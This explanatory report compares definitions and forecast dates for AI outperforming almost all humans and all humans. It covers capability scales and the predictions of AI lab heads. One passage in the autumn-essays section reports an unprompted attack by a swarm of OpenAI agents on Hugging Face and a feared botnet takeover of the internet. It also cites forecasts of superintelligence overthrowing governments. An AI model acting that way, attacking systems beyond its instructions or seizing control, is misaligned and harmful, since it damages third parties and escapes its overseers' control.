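# When AI will outperform almost all humans, and when it will outperform all humans at everything: the stages and their forecast dates

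## Which humans, which tasks, and on what terms

Researchers and company heads who forecast superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) often expect it to arrive in stages. Systems that outperform almost everybody at mental work come first, and systems that outperform everybody at everything, including physical work, come later. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described this order to the Wall Street Journal at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. The Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025) reports him saying that AI would first become "better than almost all humans at almost everything" and later surpass all humans at everything, "even robotics".

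Amodei gave a date only for the earlier step, and it was approximate. He did not know whether it would be 2027 and thought it could plausibly take longer, but he doubted it would take much longer. He said only that the later step would come "eventually", and that it would come second because good enough AI would help people build better robots. BGR's *Anthropic CEO Says Claude May Match Some Of ChatGPT's Key Features*, an account of the same interview, reports that he expects AI to surpass human intelligence by 2027, but omits the "almost" and the later step.

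Call the two steps the almost-all-humans stage and the all-humans stage. At the almost-all-humans stage, AI is better than almost all humans at almost all cognitive tasks. At the all-humans stage, it is better than every human at every task, physical work included. (Amodei said "everything" for both, but since he kept robotics for the later step, "cognitive tasks" seems the natural reading of the earlier one.)

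To forecast a date under either definition, forecasters first have to specify which people the AI must outperform, which tasks count, and on what terms they are compared. Two forecasters who agree on every detail of how the technology will develop can still predict dates many years apart because they made these choices differently.

### The comparison group

"Better than humans" can mean better than the median adult, the median member of a profession, a practitioner in the top 10%, the best living expert, or every human, and these standards are further apart than they sound.

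The United States has roughly 260 million adults and some tens of thousands of radiologists, the doctors who specialise in reading X-rays and other scans. If there are 50,000 radiologists, a round number on the high side, they make up about 0.02% of adults. A system that read scans better than everyone else but worse than every radiologist would outperform 99.98% of adults, yet no sensible hospital would let it read scans alone.

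Raising the threshold to a very high percentage does not help much. A system that beats 99.9% of American adults at reading scans is still behind 260,000 of them, about five times the assumed number of radiologists.

Radiology isn't a special case either, since most working adults do something for a living that they do better than nearly everyone else. If a workforce had 1,000 occupations of equal size, each with a single task of its own, an AI system could be worse than every practitioner at their own task but better than everyone outside the occupation. It would beat 99.9% of people at any given task, and any given person at 99.9% of tasks. By either measure it would be better than almost all humans at almost everything, yet it would do no job better than the people who hold it. The example is simplified, because real occupations overlap and real AI systems are uneven, but it shows that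 "almost all humans" means little until the forecaster specifies the comparison group.

Some forecasters do name it, and they tend to set the bar high. In an essay of October 2024, The Express Tribune notes, Amodei described future systems as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which is a far more demanding standard than beating almost all adults. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for predicting anything at all, wishes that the prediction were more precise, and tries to restate it in a form that events could prove false. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose label for AI at or above human level across most cognitive work.)

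Most of the forecasts that drew attention in November 2026 also compare AI with top experts. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures that month. The introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) describes him as warning of billions of AI agents "better than the best humans at almost everything". The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, has a similar milestone called top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. To meet that standard in radiology, our last-placed system would still have to overtake the whole profession.

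### The task set

The narrowest common choice is remote work, meaning jobs that a person can do entirely through a computer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, used it in November 2023, when he gave 2027 as his median estimate for when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Cognitive tasks are a wider set, because they include unpaid thinking and the mental part of hands-on jobs. All paid work includes nursing, plumbing and roofing. The Express Tribune reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used this set when he defined AGI as the moment when AI surpasses human abilities in all economically valuable tasks. The widest set is all tasks, which adds everything else people do, from raising children to playing football.

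Even careful writers define the same milestone in different ways. Lifland and colleagues describe TED-AI in one place as better than top experts at virtually all tasks and in another as able to automate all white-collar work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz at one point describes it as AI that can do all digital tasks. A barrister's job is white-collar, but part of it is arguing in person in a courtroom. If an AI could do every digital task in law but not that part, whether it counted as TED-AI would depend on which definition was used.

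"Almost all tasks" is also ambiguous because tasks can be counted equally or weighted by importance. If AI can do 95 of the 100 tasks in a research project, it can do almost all of them by count. But if the project's success depends on the other five, people still limit how fast it moves. Something like this was true at Anthropic in late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent weeks there and published its findings on 5 November. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year before. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

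### The terms

Even if we fix the people and the tasks, it is unclear whether a system counts as "better" when it matches a professional only at ten times the cost, or only with a person checking every step.

Some definitions include a condition on cost. The AI Impacts surveys of researchers, for example, define high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Amodei's Davos remarks include no cost condition. A system that outperformed everyone but cost more than human workers would therefore fit his description but not the surveys' definition, and the two dates could differ by the time it takes for the price to fall.

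The forecast date also depends on how reliable the AI must be. Evaluators often report the longest task that an AI completes half the time, but employers usually want a success rate closer to 100%. If a job consists of ten independent steps, a system that succeeds at 80% of steps finishes the whole job about 11% of the time, and one that succeeds at 50% finishes it about 0.1% of the time. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar argument against the fast forecasts. It argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and that real work is messier. Naam concludes from OpenAI's internal data that, between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than well-known extrapolations had predicted. He uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released data in comparable detail,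 so his argument does not directly contradict METR's findings on Anthropic's models.

The comparison also depends on how much help each side gets. The AI may work alone or under supervision, and the humans may or may not have AI tools. The AI Futures Project handles this by describing a choice that a company would face. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Because the humans in both comparisons work without AI, the bar is lower than it would be against people with good AI tools, which improve whenever the AI does.

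| Milestone | Compared with | Tasks | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's earlier step (The Express Tribune) | Almost all humans, group not named | Almost everything | None given |
| Amodei's later step (The Express Tribune) | All humans | Everything, robotics included | None given |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | The company's own software engineers, without AI | Software engineering | The company would sooner lose the engineers than the AI |
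| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | The world's best human researchers, without AI | AI research | AI works with no human researchers |
| TED-AI (Lifland and colleagues) | Top human experts | Virtually all tasks, or all white-collar work | None in the short definition |

Superintelligence requires more cognitive ability than any of these. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as AI *much* better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI could meet this definition without reaching the all-humans stage as worded, because the definition doesn't cover physical work.

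### Capability, release, use and economic effect

Forecasters also date different events. The "arrival" of a given level of AI can mean that a laboratory has a system that can do the work, that it has released the system, that large numbers of people and firms use it, or that employment, wages or output have changed as a result. Years may separate the first of these from the last. For example, a program that reads scans more accurately than any radiologist in laboratory tests still needs a regulator's approval, hospital funding and someone to accept liability before it changes how many radiologists a country employs.

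Amodei gives separate forecasts for AI's capability and its disruption of jobs. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years, but thinks AI "more capable than everyone" may exist in only one to two years. Readers who mistake the longer range for his capability forecast will think he expects the technology later than he does.

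The gap between a laboratory's best system and its best released system also matters when reading trends from public data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace of progress had stayed the same apart from a single jump. He thinks that argument fails once the scores of internal models, which METR saw, are included. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) records Christiano and Patel discussing why revenue growth was slowing if METR had found that progress had doubled. Both can be true, because revenue depends on what customers can buy and put to use, and METR was measuring models that some customers had never seen.

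People worried about catastrophe are often forecasting other events. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects alarmed statements from the weeks around the METR report. Kokotajlo expects an "intelligence explosion", a runaway speed-up in AI progress, in 2027. Christiano sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or somebody will overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR says that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. These forecasts concern three different events, none of which is AI outperforming almost all humans. The article adds that many of the premises remain hotly contested, and that even within the AI safety community most people place the extreme risks a few years away rather than a few months.

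### How forecasters state a date

A forecast is most informative when it gives probabilities for a series of dates, such as 30% by the end of 2027 and 45% by the end of 2028. Most published forecasts reduce these probabilities to a single number, in one of several ways.

A median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. For a group of forecasters, it can also mean the middle answer. A mode is the single most likely year. In AI forecasts the two usually differ, because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the remaining 45% over later years and "never". The mode of this forecast is 2027, but its median is 2029, because that is the year the running total passes 50%.

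Several newspapers overstated how much the forecasts behind *AI 2027* had changed, because they compared the old most likely year with new figures of another kind. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a detailed story in which AI reaches superhuman levels around 2027. In a note they added afterward, they explain that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives medians for AGI, understood as TED-AI. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. Some newspapers also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that came from Lifland's settings.

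One of those new figures was a model's output with every input set to its median value. Such an output can differ noticeably from a median forecast, although the two sound alike. If AI must overcome two independent obstacles, each with a 50% chance of being overcome by the end of 2028, a model with both dates set to their medians gives 2028. But the chance that both will have been overcome by then is only 25%.

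A small change in a forecaster's probabilities can also move the median date a lot. In their update of 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance under 50%, "but not so far under". A forecaster at 55% has a median in 2027, while one at 45% has a later median, so a headline can present a ten-point difference as a disagreement about the year. The same update gives a 35–65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028, so the median could fall before 2028 or later, depending on where in that range the probability lies.

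Many forecasts assume no slowdown in AI development. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, "absent any slowing down", in Patel's summary. An unconditional forecast must also account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance by some date if nobody slows down and 10% if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The unconditional forecast is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%, so the median falls after that date. Whether a slowdown would happen was still uncertain at the end of 2026. Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow its work, and thezvi reports in *AI #197* that by early December he had published a second essay on pacing the frontier, with proposals for what AI legislation should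 include.

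## Scales that rank AI systems against people

Several research groups have turned "better than humans" into scales with named levels or numerical scores, so that people who disagree about a date are at least talking about the same event. The scales still differ in which people they compare AI with, which tasks they include and which terms they use. These differences are clearest when the scales are applied to the same hard-to-classify system.

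Suppose an AI system does mathematics better than professional mathematicians and does well at many other mental tasks, but cannot learn a new job over several weeks. A new call centre worker makes mistakes in the first week, remembers the corrections and needs little help by the fifth. The system does not retain what it learned the day before, so it does not improve.

### Levels of AGI

The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind's *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It rates performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it can do at that standard. The scale has five levels of performance, plus a Level 0 for things without AI, such as calculator software.

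| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The Go program AlphaGo | None |
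| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It reaches a level only if it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks. Level 5 for a general system is artificial superintelligence (ASI).

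The percentiles in Levels 2 to 4 refer to adults who already have the skill. For example, Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. So the scan reader from the previous section, which was worse than every radiologist, doesn't reach Level 2.

Matching the levels to the two stages takes some arithmetic. With the 50,000 radiologists assumed earlier, a Level 2 system reads scans better than 25,000 of them and presumably better than everyone outside the profession, which comes to about 99.99% of adults. But in a skill that nearly everyone has, such as following a conversation, the median skilled adult is ahead of only about half the population. A general system at Level 2 might therefore outperform almost all humans at specialised tasks and only half of them at ordinary ones. Level 4 is the lowest level that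 guarantees 99% for both kinds of task, so it is the closest match for the almost-all-humans stage. (Anyone happy to call 90% "almost all" could choose Level 3.)

The all-humans stage is beyond Level 5, the top of the scale. A general system at Level 5 has to outperform every human across a wide range of non-physical tasks, but not at everything. Morris and colleagues think physical skills make a system more general but should not be a condition of AGI. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 is also bigger than it looks, since a system at the 99th percentile of 50,000 radiologists is still worse than 500 of them.

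As a narrow system, our mathematics system is at least Level 3 and perhaps Level 5. Its grade as a general system depends on which of two rules we apply. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality. They also write that, to show that a system falls short of a level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Most people can learn a job in a few weeks and our system can't, so by this rule it isn't even a Competent AGI. But a level requires only "most" tasks, and Morris and colleagues leave open whether any particular task should be compulsory. If we simply count tasks, learning a job could be one failure among hundreds of successes. They care about learning because nobody can prepare a system for every use in advance, so the strict rule seems closer to what they intend.

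### Google DeepMind's later versions

A September 2025 revision of the paper renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but kept its percentile. In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers made a larger change in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which proposes testing AI systems on ten mental faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. People take the same tests under the same conditions. Each system receives a percentile for each faculty, but no overall grade.

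A system in the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the human sample. This resembles the almost-all-humans stage, but the sample differs from the one in Levels of AGI. Burnell and colleagues want a representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school degree. A sample of 1,000 such people would probably not include a radiologist. For professional work, the 99th percentile of this group is a much lower standard than Level 4. Burnell and colleagues also warn that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and they would want further scrutiny before concluding anything from such a profile.

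The mathematics system would probably do badly on learning here, and Burnell and colleagues expect a serious weakness in even one faculty to make a system fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They note that many current systems learn only during training or from the text they are given, and think that a robust system should also retain what it learns. But good tests of learning are scarce. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build the missing evaluations. A learning test that takes an afternoon could still miss a weakness that only appears over weeks.

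A third Google DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), returns to a single scale. It uses AGI for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and equates this with Level 2. The two aren't quite the same, because Level 2 refers to the median *skilled* adult, who can, for example, read a medical scan when the median adult can't.

Their bar for ASI is far above Level 5, because an ASI has to outperform large groups of experts, not just individuals, on virtually all tasks. They suggest imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The cut-off year matters because better tools make people more capable, so "human level" keeps rising. Without a limit on tools, the experts could build a superintelligence to do the task for them.

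### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of mental test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and only a total of 100 counts as AGI.

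| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Long-term memory storage includes recalling yesterday's draft of a user's novel and formatting a balance sheet to a standard that colleagues agreed on earlier in the week. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for long-term memory storage, so our hard case is plausible.

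A later system could have full marks in everything except storage, where it still has zero, for a total of 90. A system with 9 points in every ability would also total 90. The second system could probably learn a job nearly as well as a well-educated adult, while the first couldn't learn one at all. Adding up the scores hides this difference because it lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give the first system 0 out of 10 and the second 9.

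Hendrycks and colleagues give the same example of a system that scores 90% with no memory storage, describe the result as a form of "amnesia", and recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total. Because they reserve the word AGI for a score of 100%, a system with a zero for memory storage can't qualify. The total can still mislead anyone who takes 57% to mean that AI is a bit more than halfway to AGI.

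Developers can partly make up for a model's lack of memory storage by having it reread a very long text each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" and argue that this one takes a lot of computation and breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so they would give credit to a mathematics system that could learn the call-centre job using a good enough set of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues would still want to know whether the system had the underlying ability. Testing the whole system seems better for forecasting what AI will do to jobs.

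The score also doesn't measure ability much above that of an educated adult. GPT-5 earned every available mathematics point on material from arithmetic to calculus, so outperforming professional mathematicians would not raise its score. Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure human-level ability, not specialised know-how. They use a separate term, Replacement AI, for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

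The 57% score is old for this field. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but no 2026 model. Anyone can grade a newer model by hand, because the definition consists of task descriptions rather than an automatic test, but two graders may reach different totals.

### Definitions based on work

OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted by Morris and colleagues, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues place this definition closest to Level 4. It is easier to satisfy than Altman's later wording, "all economically valuable tasks", because it requires only "most" such work. Morris and colleagues approve of the charter's focus on results rather than inner workings, but note that some signs of intelligence have no well-defined economic value, and that legal or ethical obstacles might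 keep a system from doing valuable work it is capable of. Profit alone is a worse measure. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

The charter's definition of AGI doesn't mention learning, so whether the mathematics system qualifies depends on what most jobs require. It might qualify without learning anything at work if OpenAI could train it in advance for most jobs, but it wouldn't if most jobs require weeks of learning how a particular employer does things.

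OpenAI also has an internal scale of five levels, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024: chatbots, reasoners (human-level problem solving), agents (taking actions for a user), innovators (helping with invention) and organizations (doing the work of a whole organization). The levels describe roles rather than percentiles of human ability, so a forecast of "innovators by 2027" leaves open whether the AI will match a median scientist or the best one alive. The mathematics system could also reach the levels out of order, by helping to invent new mathematics while failing at the long assignments that people would want an agent to do.

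AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng has proposed a test that directly addresses this weakness, the Turing-AGI Test. As described in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026*, a judge designs several days of computer-based work, such as call-centre training followed by calls with continuing feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. The mathematics system would fail if a few days were enough to expose the problem. Developers can't tune their systems to the test, because the judge chooses the job without announcing it. But one pass is evidence about only one job, and a lenient judge could pick an easy one.

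### Superintelligence

Most writers take their idea of the top of the scale from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, as an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition doesn't quantify "greatly", but the word matters because a system very slightly better than the best human in every domain would be an ASI at Level 5 but not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. It would fall even further short of Genewein and colleagues' ASI, which has to outperform whole research fields. The mathematics system fails all three definitions, unless Bostrom's "virtually all" allows an exception for something that matters in nearly every line of work.

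### Objections to the scales

Percentiles are meaningful only if someone has tested the people being compared. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, finds that *Levels of AGI* needs to specify further how percentiles correspond to levels. It also finds that the levels have no fixed revision procedure, and that the choice of tests remains tied to the laboratory that wrote them.

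These comparisons need large samples. A Level 3 system that outperforms 97% of skilled adults still has about a 5% chance of beating everyone in a random sample of 100, so beating 100 professionals doesn't reliably show that a system has reached Level 4. Evidence of the same strength for Level 4 takes about 300 skilled adults for every task, and no sample can prove that a system beats 100% of humans. This matters less in chess or Go, where tournaments have already found the best players, but few professions have tournaments. Burnell and colleagues answer part of the objection by setting their top mark at the 99th percentile instead of the best score in the sample, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

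"Most tasks" has a similar problem, because it needs a list of tasks. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus once offered five: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a bug-free 10,000-line program and turn written proofs into symbolic form. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), success at three of the five would be enough. The mathematics system could pass with the film, the novel and the proofs. To address the general problem, Morris and colleagues propose a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks. They expect the pass mark to be very high but below 100%, since people don't do everything well either, and leave the exact figure to later research. This is reasonable, but nobody can yet say precisely when a general system reaches Level 4.

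*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that Levels of AGI treats generality as all or nothing. Their scale, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grades generality in steps by how many kinds of task a system has mastered. The mathematics system would get some credit for its range on this scale, but counting task domains, like counting tasks, can miss the importance of learning.

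A deeper objection is that ability may not lie on a single scale. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault and Griffiths, 2026) describes AI as "jagged", meaning that it is very good at some tasks that are hard for people and prone to fail at others that look trivial. Mineault and Griffiths think the gaps come from brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it alone, so ordinary training data teaches them poorly. If they are right, more of the same data may leave some gaps open while other abilities improve.

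Genewein and colleagues reply that a single scale exists in theory. The Legg-Hutter score averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on simpler ones. But they accept that the abilities of real systems may be uneven, and they use the score only as a guide to thinking. Because the score is an average, it also can't show where a system is weak. The profiles by Burnell and colleagues and by Hendrycks and colleagues are more useful for dating the two stages, as long as forecasters also state the minimum they require in each ability.

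| Definition | Comparison group | Task set | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | Capability is enough; no release needed |
| Exceptional AGI (Morris and colleagues) | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Most cognitive tasks | Same |
| ASI, Level 5 (Morris and colleagues) | All humans | Wide range of non-physical tasks | Same |
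| 99th percentile on all ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Representative adults with upper secondary education | Tests of ten mental faculties | People and AI work under the same conditions |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Large groups of experts | Virtually all tasks | Experts limited to 2010 technology; AI also faster |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | Full marks in all ten; no cost condition |
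| Replacement AI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Human workers | Almost all tasks, physical ones included | Better and cheaper |
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Humans, group not named | Most economically valuable work | Highly autonomous |
| Five levels (OpenAI) | Mostly none; "human-level" for reasoners | Roles, from chatbot to organization | None given |
| Turing-AGI Test (The Batch) | Skilled human | A job that the judge chooses | Several days, with training and feedback |
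| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Humans, group not named | Virtually all cognitive domains of interest | Must exceed them greatly |

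## What the heads of AI laboratories have predicted

In late 2025, Anthropic was the only AI company Redwood Research knew of with an official date for AGI. That forecast, early 2027, goes back to a series of essays by Amodei. He has described the milestone in several ways since 2024, so it takes some care to tell when he changed the date and when he changed only the milestone.

### What Amodei means by "powerful AI"

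In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, Amodei listed the properties of what he calls "powerful AI". Redwood Research quotes the main ones:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and engineering. It can prove unsolved theorems, for instance, or write extremely good novels.
- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, including video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and it does this work with more skill than the most capable humans in the world.
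- It takes on assignments that last hours, days or weeks and works through them alone, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where a copy has to wait for the physical world or for slower software.

He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei compares powerful AI with the best people alive, on work that can be done remotely. Powerful AI is therefore far beyond the almost-all-humans stage, which a system could reach while remaining a worse biologist than any Nobel laureate. It falls short of the all-humans stage because nothing on his list requires the AI to do physical work itself. The closest milestone described so far in this report is TED-AI, but Amodei adds conditions on speed and quantity. A single copy working at the pace of one person would not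 meet those conditions, even if it were a remarkable scientist.

In 2024 he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and that there were also ways it could take much longer.

### Where the threshold changed and where only the date did

In January 2025, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei predicted AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", most likely in 2026 or 2027. He thought it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. His description matches the almost-all-humans stage nearly word for word, and he spoke in similar terms at Davos that month. The date was firmer than the one in his essay three months earlier, but the target was easier, because he now compared AI with almost all humans instead of Nobel Prize winners. The two essays therefore don't show whether his view of either milestone had changed.

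In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan and returned to the higher standard, "matching or exceeding" Nobel Prize winners, in place of "smarter than". Redwood Research noticed that the company's stated confidence varied. In a blog post about the recommendations, Anthropic wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and credited this to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had said only that it could come as early as 2026. In the submission, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". "We expect" suggests a probability above 50%, whereas "could" might mean 25%. Anthropic also stated in the submission, without qualification, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Redwood Research takes that to imply a probability of perhaps 80% by then.

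In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated the 2024 definition of powerful AI word for word but changed the date. He writes that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", though it could also be considerably further out. This moves the earliest date in his range from some time in 2026 to the start of 2027. In a more loosely worded passage that Axios quotes, he says that if exponential progress continues, it can't be more than a few years before AI is better than humans at "essentially everything", which, taken literally, would include physical work such as plumbing.

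At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Amodei said AI that surpasses most humans at most cognitive tasks was a small number of years away. This was the lowest threshold of the series, since "most" is weaker than "almost all" and much weaker than Nobel Prize level. Yet the date was no nearer than the one he had given for powerful AI a month before. He was probably speaking more loosely to a general audience and hadn't revised his forecast.

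In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that we are "likely" to get powerful AI if AI's scaling laws hold for only another year or two. Scaling laws are the regular relationship between the computing power put into AI and its resulting ability. His forecast range was now about June 2027 to June 2028, five months later than the range he had given five months earlier, in January, when he had written "could" rather than "likely".

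Amodei's autumn essays are mostly about danger. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone asking them to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a different threshold from outperforming humans, because an AI could be that dangerous and still be worse than most people at most jobs. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was already surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain".

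### Altman and the others

Sam Altman's predictions vary even more in what they are about. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026), he predicted in 2025 that AI would surpass human intelligence in every field by 2030. He has also said that AI may eventually take on 30% to 40% of the tasks people now do at work. These predictions seem hard to reconcile if both are about capability, since an AI that surpasses people in every field could presumably do more than 40% of their tasks. They fit better if the percentage is about how much work people will actually hand over to AI.

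In August 2026 Altman gave a much nearer date, in interviews for Heath's TIME article *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026). Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reports him saying that OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI before the end of 2026. Mark Chen, who leads research at the company, put it about 80% of the way there, though Infobae points out that no scale exists for measuring such a percentage. Altman's forecast is also hard to check, because he is the judge of whether it comes true. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, but Altman told TIME that the ability to invent new things is closest to his own idea of AGI. A system might be able to do that well before it could do most people's jobs.

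Sam Altman told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi on 2 November that AI was mostly not as smart as the best scientists at the start of the year, "and now it's mostly smarter than them" (Daily Sabah, *AI models smarter than brightest scientists*). He claimed much less about jobs, saying that AI "mostly can do a lot of parts" of white-collar work, so even by his account it still can't do a whole office job. The Bulgarian site Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* objects that he offered no concrete evidence. OpenAI had published hundreds of mathematical papers by its AI, but mathematicians complained that the company was using them to check the work for free, and checking the proofs in detail may take years.

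A month later, on 1 December, Altman said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He also expected progress to speed up again in 2027.

In late 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave March 2028 as the company's date for automated AI research. He called this an internal goal and said that OpenAI "may be quite wrong" about such dates. Redwood Research couldn't tell how much of this was prediction and how much was ambition. Automated AI research is at least an event that people can check, unlike the "singularity", the supposed point at which AI overtakes people and goes on improving faster than they can predict or control. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that humanity stands in the singularity's "foothills",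 and Altman said in July that we are more or less in it already. IT之家 reports both remarks, and neither helps much in dating the two stages.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, separates AI that is smarter than any one human from AI that is smarter than all humans together. The gap between them could be large, because a system might outperform every individual physicist and still discover less than the whole field of physics. Neither threshold is the stage at which AI outperforms all humans at everything, since a system could be smarter than everyone and still be unable to do physical work such as roofing a house.

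| Speaker and date | Threshold | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
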